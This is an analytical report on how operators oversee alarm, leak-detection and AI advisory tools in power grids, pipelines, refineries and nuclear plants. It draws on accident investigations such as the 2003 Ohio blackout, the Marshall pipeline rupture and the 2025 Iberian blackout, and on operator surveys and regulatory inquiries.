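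Plants are unusually well placed to measure how often analysts dismiss warnings of real faults and how often they pass on false ones. If staff follow up a warning, the inspection shows whether it was right. If an analyst dismisses it, the machine keeps running until it fails or until the next overhaul shows its condition. A company could estimate both rates by matching old warnings with maintenance records, whereas AVEVA's and GE's headline figures count only the successes.

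The division of responsibility also affects which problems get caught. At one company, the centre handles slower problems, which gives its specialists time to think, but the plant's own staff handle anything that could affect the plant within 24 hours. Makansi also reports that some centres had cut their staffing to the day shift, although the less experienced operators who work at night probably need the most help.

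The French power company EDF uses a program called TAMIS to check its production forecasts for errors, and limits the number of warnings its experts receive. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes how TAMIS compares each plant's next-day forecast with three years of history, scores how unusual it is, and emails the highest-ranked cases to experts for review. The short list protects the experts from alert fatigue, but its length does not depend on the number of real errors. An email listing ten cases would miss at least five errors on a day with 15, and would contain only false warnings on a day with none. Vautier and colleagues found that TAMIS balanced accuracy and computing time better than other detection methods, but this comparison does not measure how well the experts judge the cases they receive.

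Language models may eventually take over some of the vetting. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a prototype that gave one false alarm and one redundant alarm in 20 tests, most of them on healthy machines. The paper describes the 5 percent false alarm rate as significantly better than that of existing systems, but cautions that the test conditions differed. With only 20 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 25 percent.

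### PRO-AID and its language model

Argonne National Laboratory describes nuclear utilities' experience with pattern-based warnings as "less than satisfactory", because models sensitive enough to catch faults also gave too many false alarms. Argonne's own program, PRO-AID, diagnoses faults using the physics of the equipment instead. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) explains the method and adds a language model, GPT-4, to put the diagnosis into words.

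PRO-AID checks whether readings satisfy equations that must hold when everything works. In a heat exchanger, for example, the hot stream should lose as much heat as the cold stream gains. Suppose the two flows are equal, and the hot stream cools from 300 to 220°C while the cold one warms from 200 to 280°C. Both change by 80 degrees, so the difference, called the residual, is zero. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the hot stream seems to cool by only 70 degrees and the residual is 10. That residual shows that something is wrong, but this equation can't show which of the four thermometers is at fault, or whether the exchanger itself is.

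The program therefore compares several equations that use different sensors. Dave and colleagues tested it on a loop of liquid sodium at Argonne, where staff added 10°C to the reading of one thermometer on a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five equations clearly failed to balance. Three of them each replaced a different one of the other thermometers with a calculated value. If one of those thermometers had been faulty, the equation without it should have balanced. Only a fault in the altered thermometer fitted the whole pattern.

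This could help when the operator and the tool both rely on the same bad sensor, which is one of the hardest problems in oversight. It could also help monitoring centres tell instrument problems from machine failures.

The language model's explanations are less convincing. A separate program gives it the list of sensors, the possible faults and PRO-AID's results, which should make it less likely to invent anything. It named the correct thermometer and listed the equations and sensors involved, which an operator could look up. When the researchers asked why it had ruled out the other faults, it answered only that they would have produced different patterns. When they asked about a healthy thermometer, it described the readings as becoming less consistent, then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was right, but the description suggested a fault, and an operator with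 only this text would not have known which to believe.

Argonne's publicity went well beyond the evidence. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a press release claiming that the design "acts to eliminate hallucinations", and reports that the test showed the tool can be trusted in complex systems. The test involved one fault, which the staff had created themselves, and did not measure any operator's decisions. Newer language models would probably write better explanations than GPT-4, but a more fluent explanation could make a wrong diagnosis even harder to reject.

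Argonne is working with an energy service company and nuclear utilities to apply PRO-AID, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024). One project estimates the condition of equipment in real time, and another identifies which sensors a plant should add.

Idaho National Laboratory's maintenance display, VIPER, shows a diagnosis together with the data behind it. Farber and Agarwal (2024) report that plant staff received it favourably and asked for it to show the equipment's desired state for comparison and to leave out unnecessary information. Showing the desired state would make a wrong diagnosis easier to notice, though the favourable reception does not show that anyone would notice one.

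### Checking text in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants rely heavily on documents, and some of the newest AI tools search, sort or summarise them. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) draws an important distinction between tools inside and outside the control loop, which covers everything that directly influences the plant in real time, including the operators. An engineer who uses a language model to search reports of past events is outside the loop. Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, writes that the industry has used language models quite extensively for such searches in the last couple of years. Oversight should be easier outside the loop because engineers have more time to examine the results.

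Plants also use AI in maintenance planning. Planners have to combine work-order records with technicians' notes and equipment manuals. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes this mixture of data as a significant obstacle to automating the work. In a pilot at a nuclear plant, the laboratory used AI to classify work orders for the circulating water system and combined them with models that detect faults in the system's pumps. The circulating water system is not safety-related, but its failure can reduce the plant's output.

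The laboratory is also considering a chat window for VIPER, so that staff could ask questions about the plant instead of collecting the readings themselves. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, point out that staff who don't recognise a false answer may draw the wrong conclusion, and those who do may stop trusting the tool. One remedy is to have the model retrieve relevant documents and base its answer on them, so that a reader can check the answer against the documents.

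That comparison reveals invented text much more easily than omissions. If ten old reports describe a pump failure and the tool finds only eight, all eight quotations may be accurate. Finding the other two requires an independent search, as with the unflagged outage requests in California.

Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it to check the tool's work. If a drafting tool copied the wrong bolt tightness into a maintenance instruction and the reviewer missed it, a technician might follow the instruction weeks later, and the pump might not fail until an emergency. Bye warns that maintenance can introduce such hidden faults, which control room operators then have to handle. If a plant connects a document tool to a system that advises operators live, the tool can also become part of the control loop, and Bye would then hold it to the same standards as any other control room tool. Nuclear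 process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, while an AI developer may be pleased with 94 percent correct answers.

Neither Bye nor Yamani and colleagues measured how many errors plant staff catch in AI-written text. Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on trust and had begun experiments on whether colour-coding a model's confidence changes how people use its answers. They also planned to compare students with employees of the laboratory, who are closer to plant staff but don't run a plant.

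Bye also asks whether people who have only reviewed text, and never written it, will still be able to review it well. One suggestion, which Bye calls a "wild idea", is to mix good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert. A plant could try this with practice documents, like the reliance drills proposed for healthcare.

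## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators can reconstruct, minute by minute, what operators saw, said and did when the consequences were real. Most of the systems in the accidents below were not AI. They included alarm software, a leak detection program, a level gauge and switches that operators worked by hand. Unlike GridOptions, none of these proposed a remedy, so the accidents provide little evidence of how people judge a plausible but bad plan. But the operators were in much the same position as those who oversee AI, because they had to decide whether to believe a message, or the lack of one, from a system they could not fully check.

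### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio grid company. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The operators got no warning because the company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system.

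| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | Nothing |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring company, AEP, phones at 14:32 |
| 14:41–14:54 | Main alarm server fails, then its backup | Computer staff receive automatic pages but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
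| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it | Alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:36 | The regional coordinator, MISO, phones about an overload that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause | Neither side knows that the line has already failed |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | AEP tells them afterwards |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarms | The alarms are not working |
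| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | – |

For 88 minutes, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine, which is an omission error. The rest of the control system was still collecting valid measurements for most of that time. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have gone through the displays one by one, though this would have been slow. When both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed in 1 to 3 seconds could take 59 seconds. Paper charts on the wall drew flat lines because their data had frozen, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

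The operators received independent evidence by telephone from AEP, MISO, PJM, a nuclear power station and FirstEnergy's own field staff that did not fit their picture of the grid. When AEP reported the brief 14:27 disconnection, the operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant because FirstEnergy's own system showed nothing. PJM's rule of working to the more cautious of two conflicting results would have led to a better response.

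MISO was supposed to provide a second check, but its state estimator was not producing usable results. An analyst had switched off the program's automatic runs around midday to fix a data problem and forgot to switch them back on. After staff discovered this, the program still failed because its model showed a line as in service when it was out. It produced a solution at 15:41, 36 minutes after the first of FirstEnergy's three lines had failed. MISO had received the signal that Harding–Chamberlin's breakers had opened, but its software did not associate the breakers with the line. Its staff learned of the line's failure from a log that evening.

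The three lines all failed while loaded below their emergency ratings, because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, so working alarms would not have kept them in service. But with working alarms, the operators would have had up to an hour between the first failure and the cascade to move power elsewhere or cut off some customers.

A simple program could have detected the silence. Suppose a working system produces alarms at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance of no alarms is about 5 percent in a given half-hour, but only about 1 in 400 in a given hour. A warning after an hour of silence would seldom be a false alarm, and a test signal every minute would reveal the failure much sooner. Advisory tools similarly need to display the time of their last completed calculation, because otherwise a tool with nothing to recommend looks just like one that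 has crashed.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

An oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge burst at Marshall, Michigan, at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. Unlike in Ohio, where the warnings never appeared, staff saw repeated warnings and explained them away. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2012) reports that staff at the control centre in Edmonton took more than 17 hours to realise the pipeline had burst.

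Enbridge's leak detection program compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it. A leak causes a difference between the two, but so does column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that has to be filled with oil when pumping resumes after a shutdown. Within five minutes of the rupture, the program gave its most serious type of leak alarm. An analyst responsible for interpreting these alarms attributed it to column separation. The alarm then cleared, which reassured the operators, but leak alarms always cleared after a shutdown because the oil had stopped flowing.

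The next shift restarted the line at 04:04, and the alarms returned. Enbridge required operators to shut a line down if they could not clear column separation within 10 minutes. One operator pointed to a draft procedure that allowed more time. The shift lead estimated that filling the line would take about 20 minutes, but they pumped for an hour. The operator was sending in oil at 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end. The operator told the terminal there by phone that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

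In a call at 06:35, the analyst told the shift lead that the leak alarm was "false" because the program was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular: the staff had assumed column separation to explain the alarms, then used it as a reason to ignore them, so no further alarm from the program could have changed their minds. They restarted the line at 07:20 and pumped for another half-hour. The two restarts accounted for 81 percent of the 843,444 gallons that escaped, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

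This was under-reliance, since the software was right and the people overruled it. Their explanation had some basis, because the line had experienced column separation three times in the previous 12 months, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. The article also quotes Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, who estimates that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false.

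If that figure is right, a single alarm means a 1 percent chance of a leak. If the missing pressure downstream was 20 times as likely with a leak as with column separation, that chance rises to about 17 percent. If the shortage of oil at the far end was equally strong, independent evidence, it reaches 80 percent. The two are related, so the true figure would be lower. Ten more alarms from the same program would raise it very little. But even a 1 percent chance justified sending somebody to look. If an early inspection would have avoided only a tenth of the $767 million, it was worth spending up to $767,000 on it at those odds.

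The 10-minute rule existed because Enbridge had made this mistake before. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB's account of a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff in the same control centre blamed the alarms on column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. The rule was sensible because it applied regardless of what staff thought had caused the alarms. But staff could set it aside, and they did so because of the very diagnosis it was meant to guard against. An automatic stop after 10 minutes would have limited total pumping during the two restarts to 20 minutes instead of 90.

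Involving several people did not help much. The operator at the receiving terminal suspected a leak and told the shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed the idea. After the second restart, the operator in Edmonton said, "Something about this feels wrong", and went off shift. An operator on the following shift checked the records and found the previous evening's sudden pressure drop. The shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager was not convinced, partly because nobody had phoned to report a spill, and was willing to allow a third restart.

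Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell for almost 13 hours by then, but the calls had gone to local fire crews, and nobody had told Enbridge. The manager took the lack of calls from the public as a sign that there was no leak, the same kind of error the operators in Ohio made when they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was fine. A gas company worker phoned the control centre at 11:17, and staff began closing valves a minute later.

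### The faulty level gauge at Texas City

The crew at BP's refinery in Texas City had bad data, unlike the people at Marshall, who had good data and misread it. On 23 March 2005, the Texas City crew was restarting a unit and overfilled its tall distillation tower with flammable liquid. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

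The level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower was filling. In its preliminary findings, the CSB concluded that BP should not have started the tower, because the gauge, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. Earlier startups of the same tower had also produced high liquid levels and pressures.

An advisory tool fed by the same gauge would probably have advised continuing, and the level display would have seemed to support that advice. Only a different measurement could have revealed the error. If a tower with a cross-section of 10 square metres receives 100 cubic metres of liquid an hour and releases none, the level must rise by 10 metres an hour, whatever the gauge reads. Enbridge's leak program made this kind of comparison for oil, and Argonne's diagnostic program, PRO-AID, makes it for heat.

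A separate alarm is supposed to protect against a faulty gauge. If each fails in 1 startup out of 100 for unrelated reasons, both will fail together in about 1 out of 10,000. If poor maintenance causes both failures, the gauge and alarm could fail together in nearly 1 out of 100. At Texas City, both were faulty before the startup began. The best opportunity for oversight was therefore the decision to start, when there was enough time to check and the faults could have been found.

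### Alarm floods

An operator can also miss a warning because too many others arrive with it. The industry standard for alarm management, ANSI/ISA-18.2, suggests an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and treats about two as the most an operator can manage over a long period. It classes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

Before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Each operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than twelve times the threshold for an alarm flood. An operator who needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, find the right display and decide what to do can handle only 20 in ten minutes, even with no other work.

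The first minutes at Marshall also qualify. The NTSB lists three alarms almost at once when the pipe burst and at least eight more in the next five minutes. The operator was running three other pipelines and had just begun a shutdown, which produces pressure alarms of its own, so the alarms looked like part of an untidy shutdown.

Long lists of predicted problems can have the same effect. The Task Force writes that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations around 15:00 on the day of the 2003 blackout. The Task Force also states that the state estimator was not producing results at the time, which is hard to reconcile with such a list. If the list existed, it included problems on FirstEnergy's grid. The Task Force found no indication that MISO dealt with the overload that followed the first line failure.

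AI could help by grouping alarms that have a common cause and showing the operator one diagnosis instead of forty messages, but a wrong diagnosis can hide the real problem. The analyst at Marshall grouped the alarms under "column separation", which made them easier to handle but hid the leak. A tool that groups alarms should therefore also display any reading that does not fit its diagnosis, such as a pressure that stays near zero after an hour of pumping.

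### Manual voltage control in Spain

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors. One was that Spanish operators switched important voltage-control equipment by hand.

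Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Grid companies can absorb some with shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high and disconnect when it is low. Generators can also absorb reactive power, and they can adjust the amount continuously. But Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb it in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

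In the half-hour before the blackout, the grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between regions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and by 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

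| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

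The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first of these disconnections, and another 22 before the grid began to separate from Europe. In that time they would have had to notice the rise, choose the reactors and switch them by hand. ENTSO-E concludes that they could not have connected the remaining reactors in time. An advisory tool that still needed a person to approve each switch would not have changed this. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically, which would move the operators from in the loop to on the loop.

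The grid company, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintains that its reactors worked correctly but could not make up for generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. The final report partly supports this, since the panel found that several conventional generators had absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The operators could see the voltage rising, but according to pv magazine they had no live display of the generators' shortfall, so they could not easily tell how little protection they had left.

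Operators had more time earlier in the day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. Operators switched one reactor six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link to France, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Contingency analysis typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate of switching, operators could make a dozen changes between results even if the analysis ran every five minutes. Advice based on the state of the grid five minutes earlier may therefore be wrong even if the software works correctly.

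EPRI also listened to recordings of calls between control rooms. The transmission operators knew that the south had too few generators able to control voltage. They mentioned the merit order, under which the cheapest power stations run first, as an obstacle to starting more, but it is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to depart from it. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both have an interest in drawing attention to the grid company's decisions. EPRI also relied on the panel's factual report, as the final one had not yet come out. But if EPRI's account of the recordings is right, better situation awareness would not have been enough, because the operators also needed to know that they could spend money based on their own judgement.

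### When operators prevented the harm

EPRI's review also mentions a success. In December 2016, a line between Spain and France disconnected unexpectedly and oscillations developed. Operators promptly stopped the oscillations by reducing the power flowing between the two countries. The case shows that people can recover control of a disturbed grid, though it doesn't show them catching a tool's mistake.

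The two grid companies then studied the event and drew up a fuller plan for dealing with oscillations, which included reducing the transfer and changing how the direct-current link operated. The Spanish protocol also called for switching lines into service. Measures of this kind had worked in 2016 and stopped the oscillations again in 2025, but they also raised the voltage on a grid that now had less capacity to control it. An AI tool trained on past interventions could likewise learn to recommend measures that worked before but no longer suit the grid.

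EPRI covers the success in a few sentences, while the final report on the 2025 blackout runs to 472 pages. This imbalance arises partly because European rules require an expert panel for the most serious grid incidents, and a disturbance that operators end within minutes may never qualify. It is also hard to prove that an intervention prevented anything. If an operator rejects a switching plan and nothing goes wrong, the plan may have been dangerous or safe, but nobody has much reason to find out, and the operator may not think the decision worth recording.

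Accident investigations record some good judgement only because it failed to prevent an accident. The terminal operator who suspected a leak at Marshall appears in the NTSB's report because others ignored the warning. If the shift leads had listened and cancelled the second restart, they would have prevented half an hour of pumping. The accident would still have been recorded as a control room failure, because the first restart had already sent oil into the burst pipe for an hour.

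### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports cannot be used to estimate how often operators catch errors, because they cover only the missed errors that led to accidents. Suppose operators receive 1,000 wrong outputs from their software and catch 950. Of the 50 they miss, 5 cause accidents, and investigators write five reports. Someone who read all five could conclude that human checking is useless, even though the operators caught 95 percent of the errors. There would also be five reports if the operators caught only 500 errors and 5 of the 500 they missed caused accidents.

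Hindsight is a problem within each report. Someone who knows that the pipe burst will pick out "I'm leaking" as the crucial phrase in the transcript, but the operator was naming one of two possibilities. A fair test would be to give experienced operators the records from the rupture and from the three earlier column separations, without the outcomes, and ask them which one was the leak. If they could not tell, the better training the NTSB called for would probably not help.

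There is some evidence that the control room operators could have recognised the trouble at the time. The operator on the third shift found the pressure drop before anyone knew about the spill, and took it seriously enough to report it. In Ohio, the neighbouring companies recognised trouble while it was happening. In both cases somebody with the same information, or better, drew the right conclusion at the time, so the criticism of the control rooms does not rest on hindsight alone.

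Investigators also differ over what counts as a cause. In its final report on Texas City, BP stressed that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today (2005). The CSB (2007) blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the company. The two accounts are compatible, since staff overfilled the tower and BP let them start it with faulty instruments, but they lead to different remedies. A company that accepts BP's account will retrain its operators, while one that accepts the CSB's will also repair its gauges and refuse to start a unit until they work.

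To help keep the Iberian panel independent, ENTSO-E chose its two leaders from grid companies that the blackout had not affected, though the members included experts from the Spanish and Portuguese grid companies. Missing data were a bigger problem. Several power plant owners had no fault records, and the panel could not determine why some generators had disconnected.

Records of what the software displayed are just as important for judging human oversight. EPRI found nothing in the published reports it reviewed about which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed that morning. After an accident with an AI advisory tool, investigators would need the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, the data and model version behind it, and a log of what the operator opened before deciding. Without these records, they could establish that the operator made the wrong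 choice but not whether the tool had encouraged that choice.

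## What operators and auditors report

Accident reports describe control rooms when something has gone seriously wrong. To learn what operators think of their tools the rest of the time, researchers have to ask them, and regulators have begun to question the companies as well. The answers explain a good deal about why people welcome or avoid a tool, but they are much less useful for judging whether anyone catches its mistakes.

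### Fifteen Nordic operators

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed operators at the Nordic grid companies and received 15 replies. The operators saw automation as essential now that wind and solar power make the grid less predictable, but they worried about its reliability, the stress it might cause and the skills it would require. Outdated systems and too many tools in the past had made them hesitant.

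*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives the detailed answers to what is evidently the same questionnaire, so the two works should count as one piece of evidence.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
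| They will change my tasks | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Only four of these operators are satisfied with their current tools, but most expect future tools to help them, partly because they see no alternative. The Nordic electricity market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, so operators who balance the grid have four times as many periods to manage. One wrote that they could not keep doing the same work by hand every 15 minutes. Operators facing this workload may welcome automation even if they do not trust it.

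One operator wrote that tools usually go into operation before they are fully tested, and that training sometimes means learning by doing. Others wrote that developers give users little say, that bugs take too long to fix, and that the alarm system gives many different events the same priority. But some found it easier to monitor the grid's security limits than five years earlier because their tools had improved.

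Such a survey is useful mainly because developers can act on complaints like these. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar evidence from a study that interviewed European grid companies about software that proposes switching plans. The study found that many promising academic methods fail in practice because they ignore constraints such as coordination with neighbouring grids. An operator who rejects a plan for that reason is doing the job properly. The operators at Swissgrid were instead sceptical because they doubted that a machine could improve on their experience.

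Fifteen replies are too few to estimate how common any of these opinions is. Even if the 15 were a random sample from a large group, 9 optimists would be compatible with anywhere from about 32 to 84 percent of the group being optimistic. The sample was not random, because the questionnaire went out through a contact person at each company and some of the contacts never responded. The companies also keep the number of operators confidential, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Svensson argues that the consistency of the answers makes them more credible, which is partly fair, but colleagues who use the same bad software would also give consistent answers.

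### What operators can know about their own errors

Operators are the best source on whether they like a tool, how hard the work feels and why they ignore advice. Their estimates of how many errors they catch are unreliable because they seldom hear about the ones they miss.

Suppose an operator receives 50 wrong recommendations in a year and catches 30. Of the 20 missed, 5 cause visible trouble and the operator hears about them. The operator then knows of 35 errors and could honestly report catching 86 percent, although the true rate is 60 percent. Surveying more operators would not remove this bias.

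Self-reports are somewhat better evidence of under-reliance, because operators know when they have ignored a tool. They may never find out whether its advice was good, though. Trust ratings like TenneT's are also hard to interpret without a record of how often the tool is right.

The Nordic answers suggest that some operators see checking as a burden that better tools should remove. One analyst wrote "We double-check everything" and would prefer to calculate once and trust the process. An operator with balancing duties reported spending much of the working day validating forecasts of production and consumption, and expected this to get worse as automation increased.

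They may be right, depending on how many errors the checks find. A grid company could work this out. One check every 15 minutes comes to about 35,000 a year. If each check takes a minute and they expose 40 serious errors, finding each error takes nearly 15 hours of an operator's time. That would be worthwhile if such an error could leave the grid short of reserves. The company could also compare the forecasts with what happened, count the serious errors that the checks missed, and calculate the share they caught.

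Grid operators also check one another. Svensson, Osvalder and Borell interviewed 16 experts from the Nordic nuclear and grid industries for *Navigating the Future Control Room* (2024). Two who worked in grid operations said that operators often analyse incoming data separately, then meet briefly if they disagree. Interviewees hoped that decision support would remove the uncertainty that differing views create. But this could also remove a useful warning, because disagreement between colleagues is one of the few signs that an analysis may be wrong. Operators who start from the same recommendation will probably disagree less often, whether or not the recommendation is good.

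### Confidence in the ability to intervene

In her thesis, Svensson combines the questionnaire with an interview study that grew to 18 people to examine what it will mean for an operator to be in control when software does most of the work. The thesis draws on the psychological concept of perceived control, which is people's belief that they can influence their surroundings and get the results they want. Svensson recommends that companies build operators' confidence in their ability to intervene through continuous training, simulator exercises and support systems. Operators also need the authority to take over. The operators at the Yokkaichi rubber plant who phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI might have benefited from both confidence and authority.

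Svensson did not measure confidence, however, and greater confidence is useful only if it matches ability. An operator who feels sure of a skill that has faded may override good advice or mishandle a takeover. To test for this in simulator training, the instructor could ask each operator, before an exercise in which the automation fails, how likely they are to bring the grid back within limits. If ten operators each say 90 percent and only six succeed, they are badly overconfident, and more encouragement would make them more so.

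One interviewee at a grid company expected operators to make their most important decisions earlier, when they choose the input data for the algorithms. This would give them more time to think than they have in the operating hour. But a bad input can affect every recommendation that follows, and the shift of the operator who chose it may have ended by the time it causes problems.

### Loss of manual skill

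Eleven of the 16 experts interviewed in 2024 thought that more automation could turn the operator into an observer, and six were concerned about preserving skills and knowledge. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because only three of the 16 worked in grid operations and half were human factors specialists or researchers. The specialists and researchers would already have known Bainbridge's argument and may have been repeating it.

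The operators' own comments are more persuasive because they describe how the skill would be lost. A grid interviewee explained that much of today's training happens on the job because operators still make the decisions. If a computer made them, the company would have to replace that training. In the questionnaire, a power system analyst wondered whether operators would forget the manual fallback procedures. Another respondent wrote that automation teaches people how to fix bugs and how the algorithms work, and doubted that operators wanted those skills.

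The interviews and the questionnaire show that people in the industry expect a loss of skill, but neither tested anyone's skill, so they don't show that a loss has occurred. Svensson leaves how to retain skills to future research. The AutoCAMS experiments measured something related, but only in beginners.

A grid company that is about to automate a task could measure the effect on operators' manual skills by having them do the task by hand in a simulator before the change, then repeating similar exercises every year. If 15 operators took part and the changes in their times had a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average slowdown of about a minute and a half. To separate loss of skill from the effects of age or unfamiliar exercises, it would need a comparison group that still worked by hand, which might not exist.

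Testing the same people each year would still miss Bainbridge's main worry, that operators who join after the change have no manual skill to lose. Their scores could stay level, or even improve, while the control room as a whole became less capable. To detect this, the company would also have to compare new recruits with recruits from earlier years at the same stage of training.

Even operators who keep all their manual skills might not be able to fall back on them. One operator wrote that they cannot balance the grid by hand in 15-minute periods. If so, practising the old procedures will not give them enough time when the software fails. They would need a simpler way of running the grid in an emergency, perhaps with larger reserves and fewer adjustments, and would have to practise it. Oliveira and colleagues, whose report covers 84 papers by grid specialists, recommend more broadly that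 the industry develop decision support, training and operators' skills together.

### Ranking uses by the harm an error could do

Companies have limited time for training and checking, so they need to decide which AI tools should get the most of it. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper on transmission and distribution, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) propose matching the controls on each use of AI to the consequences of an error. Lower-consequence uses, such as energy reports for customers, can tolerate more automation, while higher-consequence uses, such as autonomous protection of the grid, may need conventional backup equipment and a way to operate manually.

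Other uses fall between these, and their errors take different forms. A mistake in a planning tool can affect the grid's reliability and costs for years. A tool for live operation has to be on time as well as correct. Office uses such as billing pose little operational risk but may expose customers' data.

This is a sensible starting point, and it fits the earlier formula for when oversight is worthwhile. But the consequences of an error can change from day to day. Stewart and colleagues describe how Californian utilities deliberately cut off power in dry, windy weather, because a damaged line could start a deadly fire. A tool that advised on these shutoffs could wrongly leave a line live or cause a needless blackout. Leaving the line live would be far worse on a windy day in a drought, but the blackout would be the more serious error on a calm, wet day. The same tool might therefore need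 a different level of review depending on the weather.

A high rank also does not mean that a person can do the checking. Operators could disable a faulty protection AI only after it had acted. They would then return to the conventional system, which assumes they still know how to run it. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI-based planning and operation could condition people not to understand the grid, which would weaken the manual fallback they recommend for the most dangerous uses.

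Smaller utilities may find it hardest to put such controls in place. According to Stewart and colleagues, these utilities often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to get suppliers to change them. The Nordic operators complained that they had little say over their tools, and operators at a small American utility may have even less.

### New York asks its utilities what they use

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report on their use of AI. The order opened an inquiry, although Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls it an audit. The commission was still asking for records, so it had not yet determined which utilities lacked them or had inadequate controls.

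The order gives utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will then compare these with commonly accepted AI management frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which includes Walton's article. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning.

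The commission listed possible problems including invented answers, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Its chair, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some AI projects had already benefited New Yorkers but said new tools bring risks. The utilities' first replies were cautious. National Grid said it would supply the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulation. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it used AI to improve customer service, find equipment problems early, and help with inspections and mapping.

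None of these uses involves an operator who has only minutes to accept or reject advice. The order does cover tools that give such advice, because its definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations. But an inventory can list a tool and the rule that a person must approve its advice without showing what happens when the advice is wrong. To learn that, the commission would have to ask utilities to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

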